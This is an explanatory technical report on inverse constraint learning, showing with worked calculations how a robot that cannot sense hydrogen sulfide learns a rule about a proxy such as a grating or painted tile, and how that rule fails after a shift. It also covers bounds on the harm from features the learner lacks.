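# Learning safety constraints from demonstrations when the hazard is hidden from the learner

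## How a learner infers rules from what experts avoid

In learning from demonstration, a machine works out how to do a task from recordings of someone who already does it well. One branch, inverse constraint learning, infers the rules an expert obeys from the rewarding actions the expert avoids. Researchers have developed it mainly for robots and self-driving cars, where a programmer can easily write down what the machine should achieve but not everything it must avoid. The methods work best when the machine records whatever the expert reacts to, but often it doesn't.

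Suppose a maintenance worker crosses a factory hall several times a day and always walks around a low stretch of floor covered by a steel grating, where they smell rotten eggs. The smell comes from hydrogen sulfide, a colourless gas. *Hydrogen Sulfide*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, describes it as toxic, extremely flammable and heavier than air, so it builds up in low and enclosed places. Some people can smell it at concentrations as low as 0.01 parts per million, and OSHA lists 100 parts per million as immediately dangerous to life. A robot that will later carry parts across the hall watches the worker through cameras. It has a floor map but no gas sensor, so its recordings show only a person who keeps walking around a grating. Copying the detour keeps the robot out of the gas as long as the gas stays under the grating, but the robot cannot form a rule about a gas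 it has no way to detect.

The demonstrator, here the worker, is the person or system whose behaviour the learner observes. The learner, here the robot's software, is the algorithm or person that infers a rule from that behaviour. A constraint is a rule that forbids or limits certain states or actions, whatever reward they would bring.

### Rewards, constraints and features

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where the robot is, what it carries), the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number for each state and action pair. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a way of choosing actions, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions. The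 best policy has the largest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Most methods in this field start by giving the learner a nominal reward, which represents what the demonstrator is assumed to pursue apart from the unknown constraint. This reward tends to be simple, such as "reach the far door quickly". Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most tasks have the form "do this task while not doing these other things". The task is easy to encode, but the things to avoid are mostly what people call common sense. For example, a human driver told to minimise travel time also obeys traffic rules and avoids endangering passers-by without being told to.

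Researchers express a safety constraint with a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a limit ε on the expected total cost. If ε is zero, the constraint is hard, and any state and action with a positive cost is off limits. If ε is above zero, the constraint is soft, and a policy may sometimes incur a high cost as long as the average over all its trajectories stays under the limit. For example, "never roll onto the grating" is a hard constraint, while "spend no more than a minute per shift on the grating, on average" is a soft one. Some methods use a looser soft constraint, which subtracts a penalty from the reward.

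A hard constraint and a penalty can produce the same behaviour in one place and different behaviour in another. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a small example. A short route earns 10 and a detour earns 9, yet the demonstrator always takes the detour. A ban on the short route would explain this, and so would a penalty of, say, 1.5, which lowers the short route's value to 8.5. In a place where the detour earns only 8, a learner that inferred the penalty would take the short route, while one that inferred the ban would still avoid it. This robustness is a good reason to prefer hard constraints when the rule forbids the right thing, but the learner will stick to a wrong rule just as rigidly.

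A learner can express rules only in terms of its feature space, the set of variables it can use to describe a situation. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define constraints on a particular state, a particular action, or a feature. A feature constraint bans every state and action where the feature is present. Their example is a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A specific car on a specific road may have to stay under 100 km/h because of a speed limit and under 4 m/s² because of its engine. The learner can discover both limits from driving records because the model already includes speed and acceleration. The factory robot's features include "grating" and "distance to wall" but not "hydrogen sulfide", so it cannot infer a rule that refers to the gas.

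People infer safety rules from expert behavior because many of these rules are hard to write down. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the safe gap between cars merging onto a motorway varies with speed, congestion and weather, and good drivers adjust it without being able to give a formula. A learned constraint can also be useful beyond the task it came from. Anwar and colleagues report that theirs carried over to simulated agents with different bodies or rewards.

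### The inference from a forgone reward

The central reasoning, which Scobee and Sastry trace to 2018 work by Glen Chou and colleagues, starts from the nominal reward. The learner generates trajectories that would have earned more reward than the demonstrated ones. A competent demonstrator pursuing that reward would have taken one of them if it were allowed, so each must contain something forbidden. The learner treats everything the demonstrator did as allowed, so the forbidden part of each trajectory must be something the demonstrator never did.

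In the factory, the worker takes a 35-second detour instead of the 20-second straight line across the hall. The straight line runs over bare concrete and a grating. The worker walks on bare concrete elsewhere but never touches the grating, so the learner rules out the concrete as the reason for the detour and concludes that it must not cross gratings.

Even when every relevant variable is recorded, more than one set of constraints usually fits the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three different forbidden regions each explain the same demonstrated path. Forbidding every place the demonstrator did not visit would also fit, but it would leave the learner unable to do anything new. Researchers therefore favor small constraint sets, and Scobee and Sastry rank the candidates by how probable each makes the demonstrations. Many later methods work in rounds. The learner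 plans the best route it can under its current rules, compares that route with the expert's, forbids some of what the expert avoided, and plans again until the two routes agree.

Those rounds can be dangerous if the learner has to try its routes out in the real world. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that avoids these trials. The method learns from the demonstrations how the system moves, uses that knowledge to generate nearby variations with higher reward, and treats those variations as examples of forbidden behaviour. It also uses the fact that when an optimal demonstrator stops short of a further gain, a constraint at its limit must be balancing the pull of the reward. In simulation, the method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed data, and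 it needed no unsafe examples. But the constraint it learns is still a function of the recorded state and action, so more efficient inference only sharpens the boundary in those variables.

When a variable is missing, the learner can still soundly conclude that something keeps the expert off this route, even if it has no idea what. The next step, concluding that the expert stays off because of the grating, does not follow. The grating is only the best description the learner's features allow.

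Anwar and colleagues introduce their method with such a case. An agent can reach its goal over a lower bridge or, by a longer route, over an upper one. In the real world there is a lion on the lower bridge, but the simulator in which the learner trains doesn't include it. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge, and the learner infers that "for some unknown reason" the lower bridge must be avoided. They present this as a success, which it is as long as the lion stays where it is. If the lion moves to the upper bridge, an agent following the learned rule will still cross there and meet it.

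### Hidden hazards, proxies and shifts

The lion and the gas are hidden hazards, meaning dangers that affect the demonstrator's behaviour but are missing from the learner's feature space. The lower bridge and the grating are proxies, which are observed variables that occur with the hazard in the demonstrations but are not the hazard itself. A shift is a change of place, time or population that alters how often the proxy and the hazard occur together. For example, the robot faces a shift when its owner moves it to a second plant, where the gratings are free of gas and the gas collects in a bare concrete pit.

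A shift in how often gratings and gas occur together can cause two kinds of error. The robot wastes fifteen seconds where there is a grating but no gas, and it drives into the gas where there is no grating to warn it. Only the second error is a safety failure, so safety depends on the probability of the hazard where the proxy is absent. If that probability stays near zero, a rule based on a badly mistaken reason can still protect the robot well.

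Human learners face the same difficulty, which researchers who study culture call causal opacity. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes opaque behaviours as ones whose purpose or causal relevance "may not be obvious to an observer". This section uses the term more strictly, for practices whose effect nobody can work out by watching or performing them. The demonstrator may not know the reason either. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, mention indigenous American traditions of processing corn into masa, which teach the procedure but not its nutritional benefit. Some Fijian food rules for pregnant women may be similar. Such a practice can reflect a real danger that no living practitioner perceives.

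Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that learning bare procedures takes little effort and suits a stable world, while learning goals and causes takes more effort and suits a changing one. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, make a similar point with an imagined apprentice who sees adults wrap sinew around an arrow just below its stone tip. The wrapping is mainly there to stop the shaft from splitting, but it looks as if it holds the tip on. The apprentice's mistake does no harm as long as there is sinew. When there is none, the apprentice fits a copper ring that grips only the tip, and the shaft splits on the first impact. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why copying without knowing the reason can work for years with no sign of a problem.

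### What the demonstrator could see

Some unrecorded hazards do not lead experts to take a detour. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish hidden confounders that the expert can observe from those nobody can. Hidden confounders are unrecorded variables that influence both the demonstrator's actions and their outcomes. In their example, a learner imitates airline ticket prices. The pricing experts know about seasons and upcoming events, which the dataset omits. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the final prices, but the experts do not know these costs when they set their margins. A recorded action therefore combines the expert's deliberate choice with a disturbance. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, calls the confounders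 that the expert observes privileged information and the others confounding noise.

A learner should filter out noise but recover what it can of the expert's privileged information, which is the reason the expert's behaviour is worth copying. Shao and colleagues report that in a simulated version of the ticket example, algorithms that did not distinguish between the two failed to imitate the expert correctly.

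Whether a worker notices hydrogen sulfide can depend on its concentration. At low concentrations the worker smells it and turns aside, and the detour is evidence of the gas. At high concentrations, OSHA warns, people quickly lose the ability to smell it. The worker may then walk straight across the grating, and the crossing will be recorded as permitted. If the fumes make the worker stagger, the recording will contain an unintended swerve. When neither the worker nor the learner perceives a hazard, and no inherited rule guards against it, the learner has nothing to infer from. The robot at the start at least had a record of the worker avoiding the hazard.

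Most imitation methods assume that the learner observes every variable the expert acted on. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) points out that both direct copying and reward inference rely on this assumption. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a driving example in which other cars sound their horns but the training data contain only images. A driver who reacts to a horn will seem in those images to be reacting to something else.

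Three other failures can look similar but need different remedies. The first is causal confusion, in which the true cause is in the learner's data but the learner picks the wrong variable; the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) includes full observation of the expert's inputs in its definition. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving network that sees the road and the dashboard and learns to brake when the brake light comes on. Masking the dashboard makes it drive better, because it can still see the pedestrian. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) found that a robot arm could learn to rely on a bowl that had always stood beside the coffee cup, and then fail to make coffee once the bowl was gone. Masking the grating would not help the factory robot, since no camera image contains the gas. Second, the learner may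 never have encountered the hazard. If there had been no leak during the recordings, the worker would have walked straight across, leaving no detour to explain. Third, a detour may reflect habit, excess caution or ignorance of a shortcut rather than a rule. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) lists as a limitation that its method would probably learn constraints that make imperfect demonstrators' poor choices look optimal.

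If a competent demonstrator avoids gratings because of dangerous gas that the learner cannot detect, the learner sees the avoidance but not the reason, and infers a rule about gratings. The demonstrations alone cannot show when this rule will protect the learner, because a rule about gratings and a rule about gas fit them equally well as long as gratings and gas occur together.

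## A worked calculation of how the rule moves to a proxy

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, maximum likelihood constraint inference, is simple enough to work through by hand, which shows how a learner ends up with a rule about gratings instead of gas. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) still builds on the algorithm's central steps, using them to find the constraints shared by experts with different preferences.

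### How the algorithm scores a rule

The algorithm starts from a forecast of what the demonstrator would do if there were no unknown constraint. The forecast uses a model that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) for noisy records of driving and navigation. In this model, a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward:

P(route) = e^(reward of the route) / Z

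Z is the sum of e^(reward) over every possible route, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula describes a demonstrator who usually picks a good route but not always the best one. In the factory hall, the straight line takes 20 seconds and the detour 35. If every ten seconds lowers the reward by one unit, and these are the only two routes, the straight line is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as the detour. Under this model, the worker would take the straight line on 82% of trips.

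Adding a constraint removes routes from the forecast and scales up the probabilities of the remaining routes by the same factor so that they sum to 1. If the removed routes had total probability p, each remaining route becomes 1/(1 − p) times as probable. A set of N independent demonstrations that avoids all the removed routes therefore becomes (1/(1 − p))^N times as probable. But if even one demonstration took a removed route, the probability of the whole set drops to zero.

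Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate constraints as equally plausible at first, so the best candidate is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. This candidate forbids the largest share of expected traffic without forbidding anything a demonstrator did. The score depends only on p and N, so a ban on the real danger scores no better than a ban on something that always accompanies it.

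If this score were the only criterion, a ban on everything the demonstrators did not do would always score highest. To avoid that, Scobee and Sastry build the set of constraints from single states, actions and features. For each candidate, the algorithm calculates the share of expected routes that would touch it at least once. It adds the candidate with the largest share, recalculates the forecast, and repeats. This method is called greedy because it takes the best single addition at each step without looking ahead. Finding the best combination is computationally hard, but the greedy choice always covers at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would cover.

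The algorithm compares the recorded routes with the model's expected routes using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It stops adding rules when the next one would reduce this divergence by no more than a set threshold, which is 0.1 in Scobee and Sastry's main results. A rule that deletes a share p of the routes still expected reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p), so at a threshold of 0.1 a rule must delete more than 9.5% of those routes to be added.

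Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because it does not grow with the number of demonstrations. As a result, a rule that excludes few of the expected routes stays below the threshold no matter how many demonstrations support it. Suppose that 5% of expected routes cross a dangerous spot and that none of 1,000 demonstrations does. Forbidding the spot would make the demonstrations more than 10^22 times as probable, but it would reduce the divergence by only 0.05, so the algorithm does not forbid it. The algorithm may never forbid a hazard that lies away from the usual routes.

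In a simulated test on a 9-by-9 grid, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and several forbidden squares from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because the model gave that move a low probability even without a ban. Lowering the threshold added false rules, which more demonstrations removed. Shah and colleagues also got false rules with 20 demonstrations from two kinds of simulated expert, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. Their algorithm correctly forbade the water tiles but also forbade several safe tiles that neither kind of expert had visited.

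### People walking around an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers, who walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the nominal reward from walks through the same space without the obstacle. Location was the learner's only feature, so it could only forbid squares. It forbade some of the squares under the obstacle, and this was enough for the model to predict very little traffic over the rest of the obstacle. It also forbade three squares that had no obstacle.

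Scobee's doctoral thesis, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), compares the traffic the model predicts under the learned rules with the traffic it predicts under the obstacle's true outline. The learned rules, including the three false squares, fit the walkers better because they shift more of the predicted traffic to the left of the obstacle. Scobee suggests that an "unmodeled effect" may have influenced the walkers. If so, the learner had no variable for whatever made people favour the left, and its ban on three harmless squares was a proxy for that preference.

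The rule about the obstacle itself depends only on its position, so it would fail if someone moved the obstacle, just as the rule about the lower bridge fails when the lion moves. The experiment was designed to detect a change in a familiar room, so this is not a flaw in it, but it does limit what the result shows. The algorithm learned where people did not walk, with no way to represent what they were avoiding.

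The recordings appear to come from an earlier experiment by Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), described in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Scobee and Sastry thank four of those researchers for sharing data, and in both studies 16 people walked through a room with and without a coffee spill. Fisac and colleagues deliberately left the spill out of the robot's model, and they drew a more cautious conclusion from the detours. Their simulated drone tracked how well its model explained the person's movements. When the person swerved for no reason included in the model, the drone lowered its confidence in its predictions and gave the person more room. It almost always kept a safe distance, while versions with a fixed level of confidence came closer. This method only requires the drone to detect that its model is missing something, so it does not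 identify where a robot may safely go, which is the purpose of a constraint.

A learner with a feature for wet floors could have inferred a more useful rule, one that also applies in new places with wet floors. Scobee's thesis describes this as a benefit of learning constraints on features. The feature has to be the right one, though, because a mistaken rule about a colour of paint affects every floor with that paint, not just the one room affected by a mistaken rule about a square.

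### A painted tile that always marks the hazard

The next example is this report's own, with invented numbers chosen to be easy to check. Replace the grating in the factory hall with a yellow painted tile over which the gas can collect. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Without any constraint, 30% of routes cross the tile, and the learner's model has this figure right.
- Trips are independent of one another, and gas is either over the tile for a whole trip or absent for all of it.
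- The worker always notices the gas and never crosses the tile when it is there. On other trips the worker chooses routes just as the model predicts, and so crosses 30% of the time.
- The learner can forbid paint but has no variable for gas.

Suppose first that gas is always over the tile, so all 20 demonstrations avoid it. Forbidding paint rules out 30% of the expected routes, which makes the demonstrations (1/0.7)^20, or about 1,250, times as probable. A worker with no reason to avoid the tile would have only about a 1 in 1,250 chance of missing it on all 20 routes. The reduction in KL divergence is 0.36, well above the threshold of 0.1, so the learner adopts the rule.

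Suppose an engineer fits a gas sensor, records 20 more trips, and adds "gas" to the list of candidates. Forbidding gas rules out the same 30% of routes and raises the likelihood of the demonstrations by the same factor of 1,250. The two rules fit the demonstrations equally well, and would still do so after 20,000 such trips. The sensor lets the learner consider the right rule, but the learner can identify it only from trips where paint and gas do not coincide, or if someone tells it which rule is right.

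The algorithm can even rank the wrong rule above the correct one. Suppose the hall has a second, harmless painted tile, crossed by another 5% of unconstrained routes, and no route crosses both tiles. The worker never uses the 30% of routes that cross the first tile, so the second tile lies on 5 of every 70 remaining routes, or 7.1%. There is a 23% chance that all 20 demonstrations miss it. When that happens, forbidding all paint removes 35% of the expected routes, while forbidding only the first tile's position removes 30%. The demonstrations are 4.4 times as probable under the paint rule, so the learner chooses it and bans a safe tile. The algorithm selects whichever ban removes the most expected traffic, as long as no demonstration contradicts it.

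### When the hazard is there nine times in ten

Few real proxies are perfect. Suppose the gas is over the tile on 90% of trips, and the hall again has only one painted tile. The worker now crosses the tile on 30% of the remaining 10% of trips, which is 3% of all trips. The probability that 20 demonstrations contain no crossing is 0.97^20, or 0.54. In slightly more than half of such datasets, then, the learner adopts the ban with the same factor of 1,250 as before and has no sign that the tile is sometimes safe.

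In the other datasets at least one crossing appears, so the learner cannot infer the ban. Scobee and Sastry state that the algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. With 100 demonstrations, the probability of no crossing falls to 0.97^100, or about 0.05, so the learner loses the rule 95% of the time. More demonstrations helped in the grid simulation because the true constraints held in every one of them, but here they make the learner more likely to lose a rule that was right nine times in ten.

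Without the rule, a robot that chooses routes as the model does will cross the tile on 30% of trips, and gas will be there on nine in ten of those, or 270 exposures per 1,000 trips. The ban would prevent all of them and cause 30 needless detours, on trips when the robot would have crossed while the tile was clear. The worker's harmless crossing ruled out the ban because the learner had no way to record that the air was clean.

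McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the algorithm so that a constraint can tolerate some probability of entering a forbidden state. The tolerance covers chance in the movement itself, such as a slip on a wet floor. It must be at least as high as the probability of entering the state under any demonstrated action. A worker who deliberately steps onto the tile enters it with probability 1, so the tolerance must be 1, which amounts to no constraint. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, handle violations of differing severity, but their method needs someone to rank groups of demonstrations. In the factory, that person would have to know which crossings took place in clean air.

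### What a penalty measures

A soft constraint copes better with the occasional crossing, because it can become weaker without disappearing. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, learn a penalty for each feature. They adjust the penalties until the features the model expects to see match, on average, the features in the demonstrations. If the only choice is whether to cross the painted tile, this amounts to matching the worker's crossing rate. A penalty w changes the forecast to

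P(cross) = 0.3 × e^(−w) / (0.3 × e^(−w) + 0.7)

Without a penalty, the odds of crossing are 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.429. The worker's 3% crossing rate gives odds of 0.03 to 0.97, or 0.0309. The penalty must therefore divide the odds by 13.9, so it is the natural logarithm of 13.9, or 2.63. In another hall, identical except that gas is over the tile on only 10% of trips, the worker crosses 27% of the time, and the same calculation gives a penalty of 0.15.

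| Trips with gas over the tile | Worker's crossing rate | Chance of no crossing in 20 demonstrations | Chance of no crossing in 100 | Penalty on paint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.04 | below 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 3% | 0.54 | 0.05 | 2.63 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 | no finite value |

These are the penalties a learner would reach with unlimited demonstrations. With only 20, one crossing gives a penalty of 2.10 and two give 1.35, so one exception weakens the rule but does not remove it. If there are no crossings, the best-fitting penalty grows without limit, and the soft constraint becomes a hard one.

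The gas is equally dangerous in every row of the table, and the worker never walks into it. The penalty changes only with how often gas was present at the site during the recordings. Someone who reads a penalty of 0.15 as "paint is a minor concern" will badly misjudge the one trip in ten when gas is present. If a robot uses that penalty in the hall where gas is present 90% of the time, it will cross on 27% of trips and meet gas on 243 of every 1,000 trips.

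Glazier and colleagues argue that penalties on features can transfer to new settings that share those features. Their tests attach the true penalty, usually 50, to squares, actions and colours that the learner observes, so it makes sense to transfer the penalty with the feature. If the learner penalises paint but the actual hazard is gas, the penalty is safe to transfer only if paint and gas occur together as often in the new setting as in the original one.

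Even at the original site, matching the worker's behaviour does not make the robot as safe as the worker. With a penalty of 2.63, the robot crosses the tile on 3% of trips, as often as the worker. The worker crosses only when the air is clean, but the robot crosses at random, so nine in ten of its crossings are through gas, which makes 27 exposures per 1,000 trips. A test that compared only crossing rates would not detect this difference.

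A learner also cannot tell from crossing rates which explanation is correct. A worker who mildly dislikes paint and a worker who always refuses to enter gas can both cross on 3% of trips. If trips are independent, as this calculation assumes to keep the arithmetic simple, the two explanations give every possible set of recordings the same probability. But real leaks may last for hours. The worker's crossings would then come in clusters, separated by long stretches of complete avoidance, and a learner that looked at timing could suspect a hidden cause.

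### Two errors after a move

The owner moves the robot from the 90% hall to a new plant without retraining it. A painted tile again lies on 30% of unconstrained routes, but gas is over it on only 10% of trips. Another 20% of routes cross an unpainted dip in the concrete, where gas collects on 90% of trips. No route crosses both, and the robot spreads its trips over the available routes in the proportions the model gives. The table shows expected results per 1,000 trips. A needless detour is a trip on which the robot avoids the painted tile only because of its rule, when there is no gas over the tile.

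| Robot's rule | Original hall: exposures | Original hall: needless detours | New plant: exposures | New plant: needless detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 270 | 0 | 210 | 0 |
| Ban on paint | 0 | 30 | 257 | 270 |
| Penalty of 2.63 on paint | 27 | 27 | 252 | 243 |

In the original hall, the ban was the safest rule by far. In the new plant it causes nine times as many needless detours, and the robot meets gas on about a quarter of its trips. The detours waste time, and the owner will probably notice them, because the robot keeps carrying its loads around a tile that everyone else uses. The exposures are harder to spot, because the robot breaks none of its learned rules when it enters the dip, and its cameras record an ordinary trip.

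The ban on paint also causes more exposures than having no rule at all. The robot shifts its trips from the painted tile to the other routes, some of which lead through the dip. The dip's share of the traffic rises from 20% to 28.6%, and total exposures rise from 210 to 257. The penalty increases exposures by nearly as much, because it also removes most of the traffic from the tile.

These figures depend on the invented layout, and a different one could make the old rule harmless or even useful. Under these assumptions, the ban increases exposure whenever a trip that avoids the paint is more likely to meet gas (25.7% in the new plant) than a trip that crosses it (10%). Neither figure appears in the recordings from the original hall, so the owner needs some outside knowledge of how much the learner's features leave out to bound the harm in advance. More demonstrations from the original hall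 would only give the owner a more precise estimate of how often the worker there crosses yellow paint.

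## A bound on the harm from features the learner lacks

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) defines the teaching risk, a measure of how much the learner's features leave out. It is 0 when the learner can observe everything the true reward depends on, and 1 when the reward depends only on things the learner cannot observe. The paper proves that if the risk is small, a learner that imitates well also performs well. The learner infers a reward rather than a set of bans, so the result applies more directly to penalties than to hard constraints.

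### The part of the reward the learner cannot see

Haug and colleagues write the features of a state s as a list of numbers, φ(s). The true reward is a weighted sum of these features, w*·φ(s), with the weights w* scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The learner receives only Aφ(s), where A is a fixed matrix they call the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A deletes some features. It can also blend them, as a sensor that responds to two gases would.

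Some changes in the features leave Aφ(s) exactly as it was, so the learner cannot see them. The teaching risk ρ is the length of the projection of w* onto these hidden directions:

ρ = the largest value of w*·v, over all v of length at most 1 with Av = 0

Suppose a robot is rewarded for progress across the factory hall and penalized for exposure to gas, with weights (0.6, −0.8). If it has no gas sensor, the hidden direction is the gas axis and the risk is 0.8. If it could measure gas but not progress, the risk would be 0.6. Lengths combine by their squares, so the risk falls slowly as features are added. A learner that observes 75 of 100 equally weighted features still has a risk of 0.5.

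The number of sensors is a poor guide to the risk. A single sensor that measures progress plus gas gives a risk of 0.99, which is worse than having no gas sensor, because a gain in progress can offset a fall in gas in the reading. A single sensor that measured 0.6 times progress minus 0.8 times gas would bring the risk to 0, because its reading would be the reward.

The teaching risk also depends on the units of the features. If an engineer records gas in a unit ten times smaller, the readings become ten times larger and the weight on gas becomes ten times smaller. Once w* is rescaled to length 1, the risk drops from 0.8 to 0.13, although nothing in the hall has changed. A teaching risk is therefore meaningful only alongside the range of the features.

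### An optimal demonstration that can teach the worst behaviour

Haug and colleagues call the demonstrator a teacher, because the demonstrator chooses what to show. Their main example is a row of five cells whose unscaled rewards, from left to right, are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. The best policy is to move right, then alternate between cells 4 and 5. The learner's only feature is whether the agent is in the central cell. That cell's reward is zero, so the teaching risk is 1.

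The learner looks for a policy that matches the teacher's in the features it observes, which here means visiting the central cell as often as the teacher does. If the teacher demonstrates the best policy, its mirror image also matches, but it makes the agent head left and alternate between cells 1 and 2, which is the worst possible behaviour. The teacher can limit the harm by heading for the centre and alternating between cells 3 and 4. Among policies that do not randomise, the only other match is then to alternate between cells 3 and 2.

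| Teacher's demonstration | Long-run reward per step | What the learner may do instead | Long-run reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between cells 4 and 5 | 0.75 | Alternate between cells 1 and 2 | −0.75 |
| Alternate between cells 3 and 4 | 0.25 | Alternate between cells 3 and 2 | −0.25 |

The safer demonstration reduces the reward of a learner that would have gone to the correct side from 0.75 to 0.25 per step. If the learner is equally likely to pick either side, its average reward is zero with either demonstration. The safer one is better only for a teacher who cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average. In the factory, a worker who knew that the robot had a height map but no gas sensor might walk around every low spot, whether or not it contained gas.

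### What the bound guarantees

Let μ(π) be the expected total of each feature under a policy π, with later steps counting for less. The policy's true performance is then w*·μ(π). Theorem 1 starts from a learner that has matched the teacher's totals in its own features to within ε, so that the length of A(μ(teacher) − μ(learner)) is below ε. The gap in their true performance then satisfies

gap < ε / σ(A) + ρ × diam

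- ε is the imitation error, as measured in the learner's features. More demonstrations and better training can reduce it.
- σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any difference at right angles to the hidden directions. It is 1 if A only deletes features. If a sensor barely responds to something, σ(A) is small, and a tiny measured error can correspond to a large real one.
- ρ is the teaching risk.
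- diam is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, so it reflects how differently an agent could behave in this environment.

The proof splits the difference between the teacher's and the learner's totals into two perpendicular parts, one hidden from the learner and one visible. The visible part has a true length less than ε/σ(A), and because w* has length 1, it changes the reward by less than ε/σ(A). The hidden part has length at most diam, and each unit of it changes the reward by at most ρ, so it changes the reward by at most ρ · diam. Adding the two limits gives the theorem.

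Suppose that in the hall, progress and gas each lie between 0 and 1 at every step, and each step counts 10% less than the one before. Each total is then at most 10. If every combination of totals is possible, diam is 14.1. With an imitation error of 0.1, the bound is 0.1 + 0.8 × 14.1, or 11.4. Perfect imitation would lower it by only 0.1. The harm from gas alone can reach 8. The bound is higher because diam includes differences in progress that the learner has already matched.

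### Optimal behaviour that looks like a mistake

By Proposition 1, if the teaching risk is above zero, a policy that is optimal under the true reward is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, except the reward that is zero everywhere. When the learner tries to explain the expert's behaviour in the five-cell example, it can only suppose that the central cell is good or bad. If the cell is good, an expert who passes through and never returns is making a mistake, and if it is bad, an expert who starts on the left should have stayed there.

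In their proof, Haug and colleagues assume that the achievable feature totals form a solid shape with a smooth boundary. One such shape is a disc of radius 1, with progress on the horizontal axis and gas on the vertical axis, both measured relative to typical levels. If the reward gives progress a weight of 0.6 and gas a weight of −0.8, the best point on the disc is (0.6, −0.8). A learner that observes only progress sees 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. It expects an expert to reach 1 if it thinks progress is good, or −1 if it thinks progress is bad. The best point has a progress value of 1 or −1 only when gas has no weight in the reward.

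By Theorem 2, the learner can express at least one reward under which the expert's optimal policy falls short of the apparent best by at most diam × ‖A‖ × ρ/√(1 − ρ²), where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a difference. For the disc, this bound is 2.67, while the actual shortfall is 0.4. The bound goes to zero as the risk does.

The smoothness assumption matters because the achievable totals in a decision process with finitely many states and actions form a shape with flat sides and corners. An optimal policy at a corner can still look optimal to a learner that lacks a feature. For example, if a worker can make the most progress while avoiding all gas, the worker's behaviour will look optimal to a learner that observes only progress. A learner therefore cannot use optimal-looking demonstrations to confirm that it has every feature, although puzzling demonstrations may be a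 sign that some are missing.

### Gridworld tests and feature teaching

Haug and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated 20-by-20 grid divided into 100 blocks, with one feature per block and random reward weights. They gave learners random worldviews of between 1 and 100 dimensions, five of each size, and had each learner imitate an optimal teacher. The learners' performance varied less when the teaching risk was lower. But many learners with a fairly high risk also did well, and the researchers call their bound "overly conservative in general".

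Learners with a high risk did better when distant rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones, because knowing about one good block was then enough, even if it was far away. This is less reassuring for safety, because a robot that knows a good destination can still run into gas on the way.

The teacher can reduce the risk by adding a feature to the learner's worldview, for example by installing a sensor on a machine or teaching a person that some overlooked quantity matters. Adding w* itself would remove the risk in one step, but that would amount to telling the learner the true reward, so the researchers limit the teacher to a fixed list of teachable features. Their greedy method adds the feature that lowers the risk most, lets the learner imitate the teacher again, and repeats.

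Suppose the reward weights are 0.6 for progress, −0.64 for gas and 0.48 for battery charge, and the learner observes only progress. Its risk is 0.8. Adding gas would reduce it to 0.48, while adding battery charge would reduce it to 0.64, so the method adds gas first.

In 100 runs on smaller grids with two very good blocks and two obstacles, the method usually began by teaching one of those four. In a larger comparison with 70 teachable features, it clearly outperformed choosing features at random. Another method, which simulated the learner with every candidate feature and picked the best performer, did slightly better, but it took far longer and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

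### What the teacher has to know

The greedy method still requires the teacher to know the true weights and which directions are hidden from the learner. In the reviews published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one of the paper's reviewers asked how anyone could compute the risk in practice, since people usually use inverse reinforcement learning when they do not know the weights. The reviewer later wrote that the researchers' response had helped to clarify this. In the paper, the teacher computes the risk, because the learner's worldview hides the part of w* that the learner would need to compute it.

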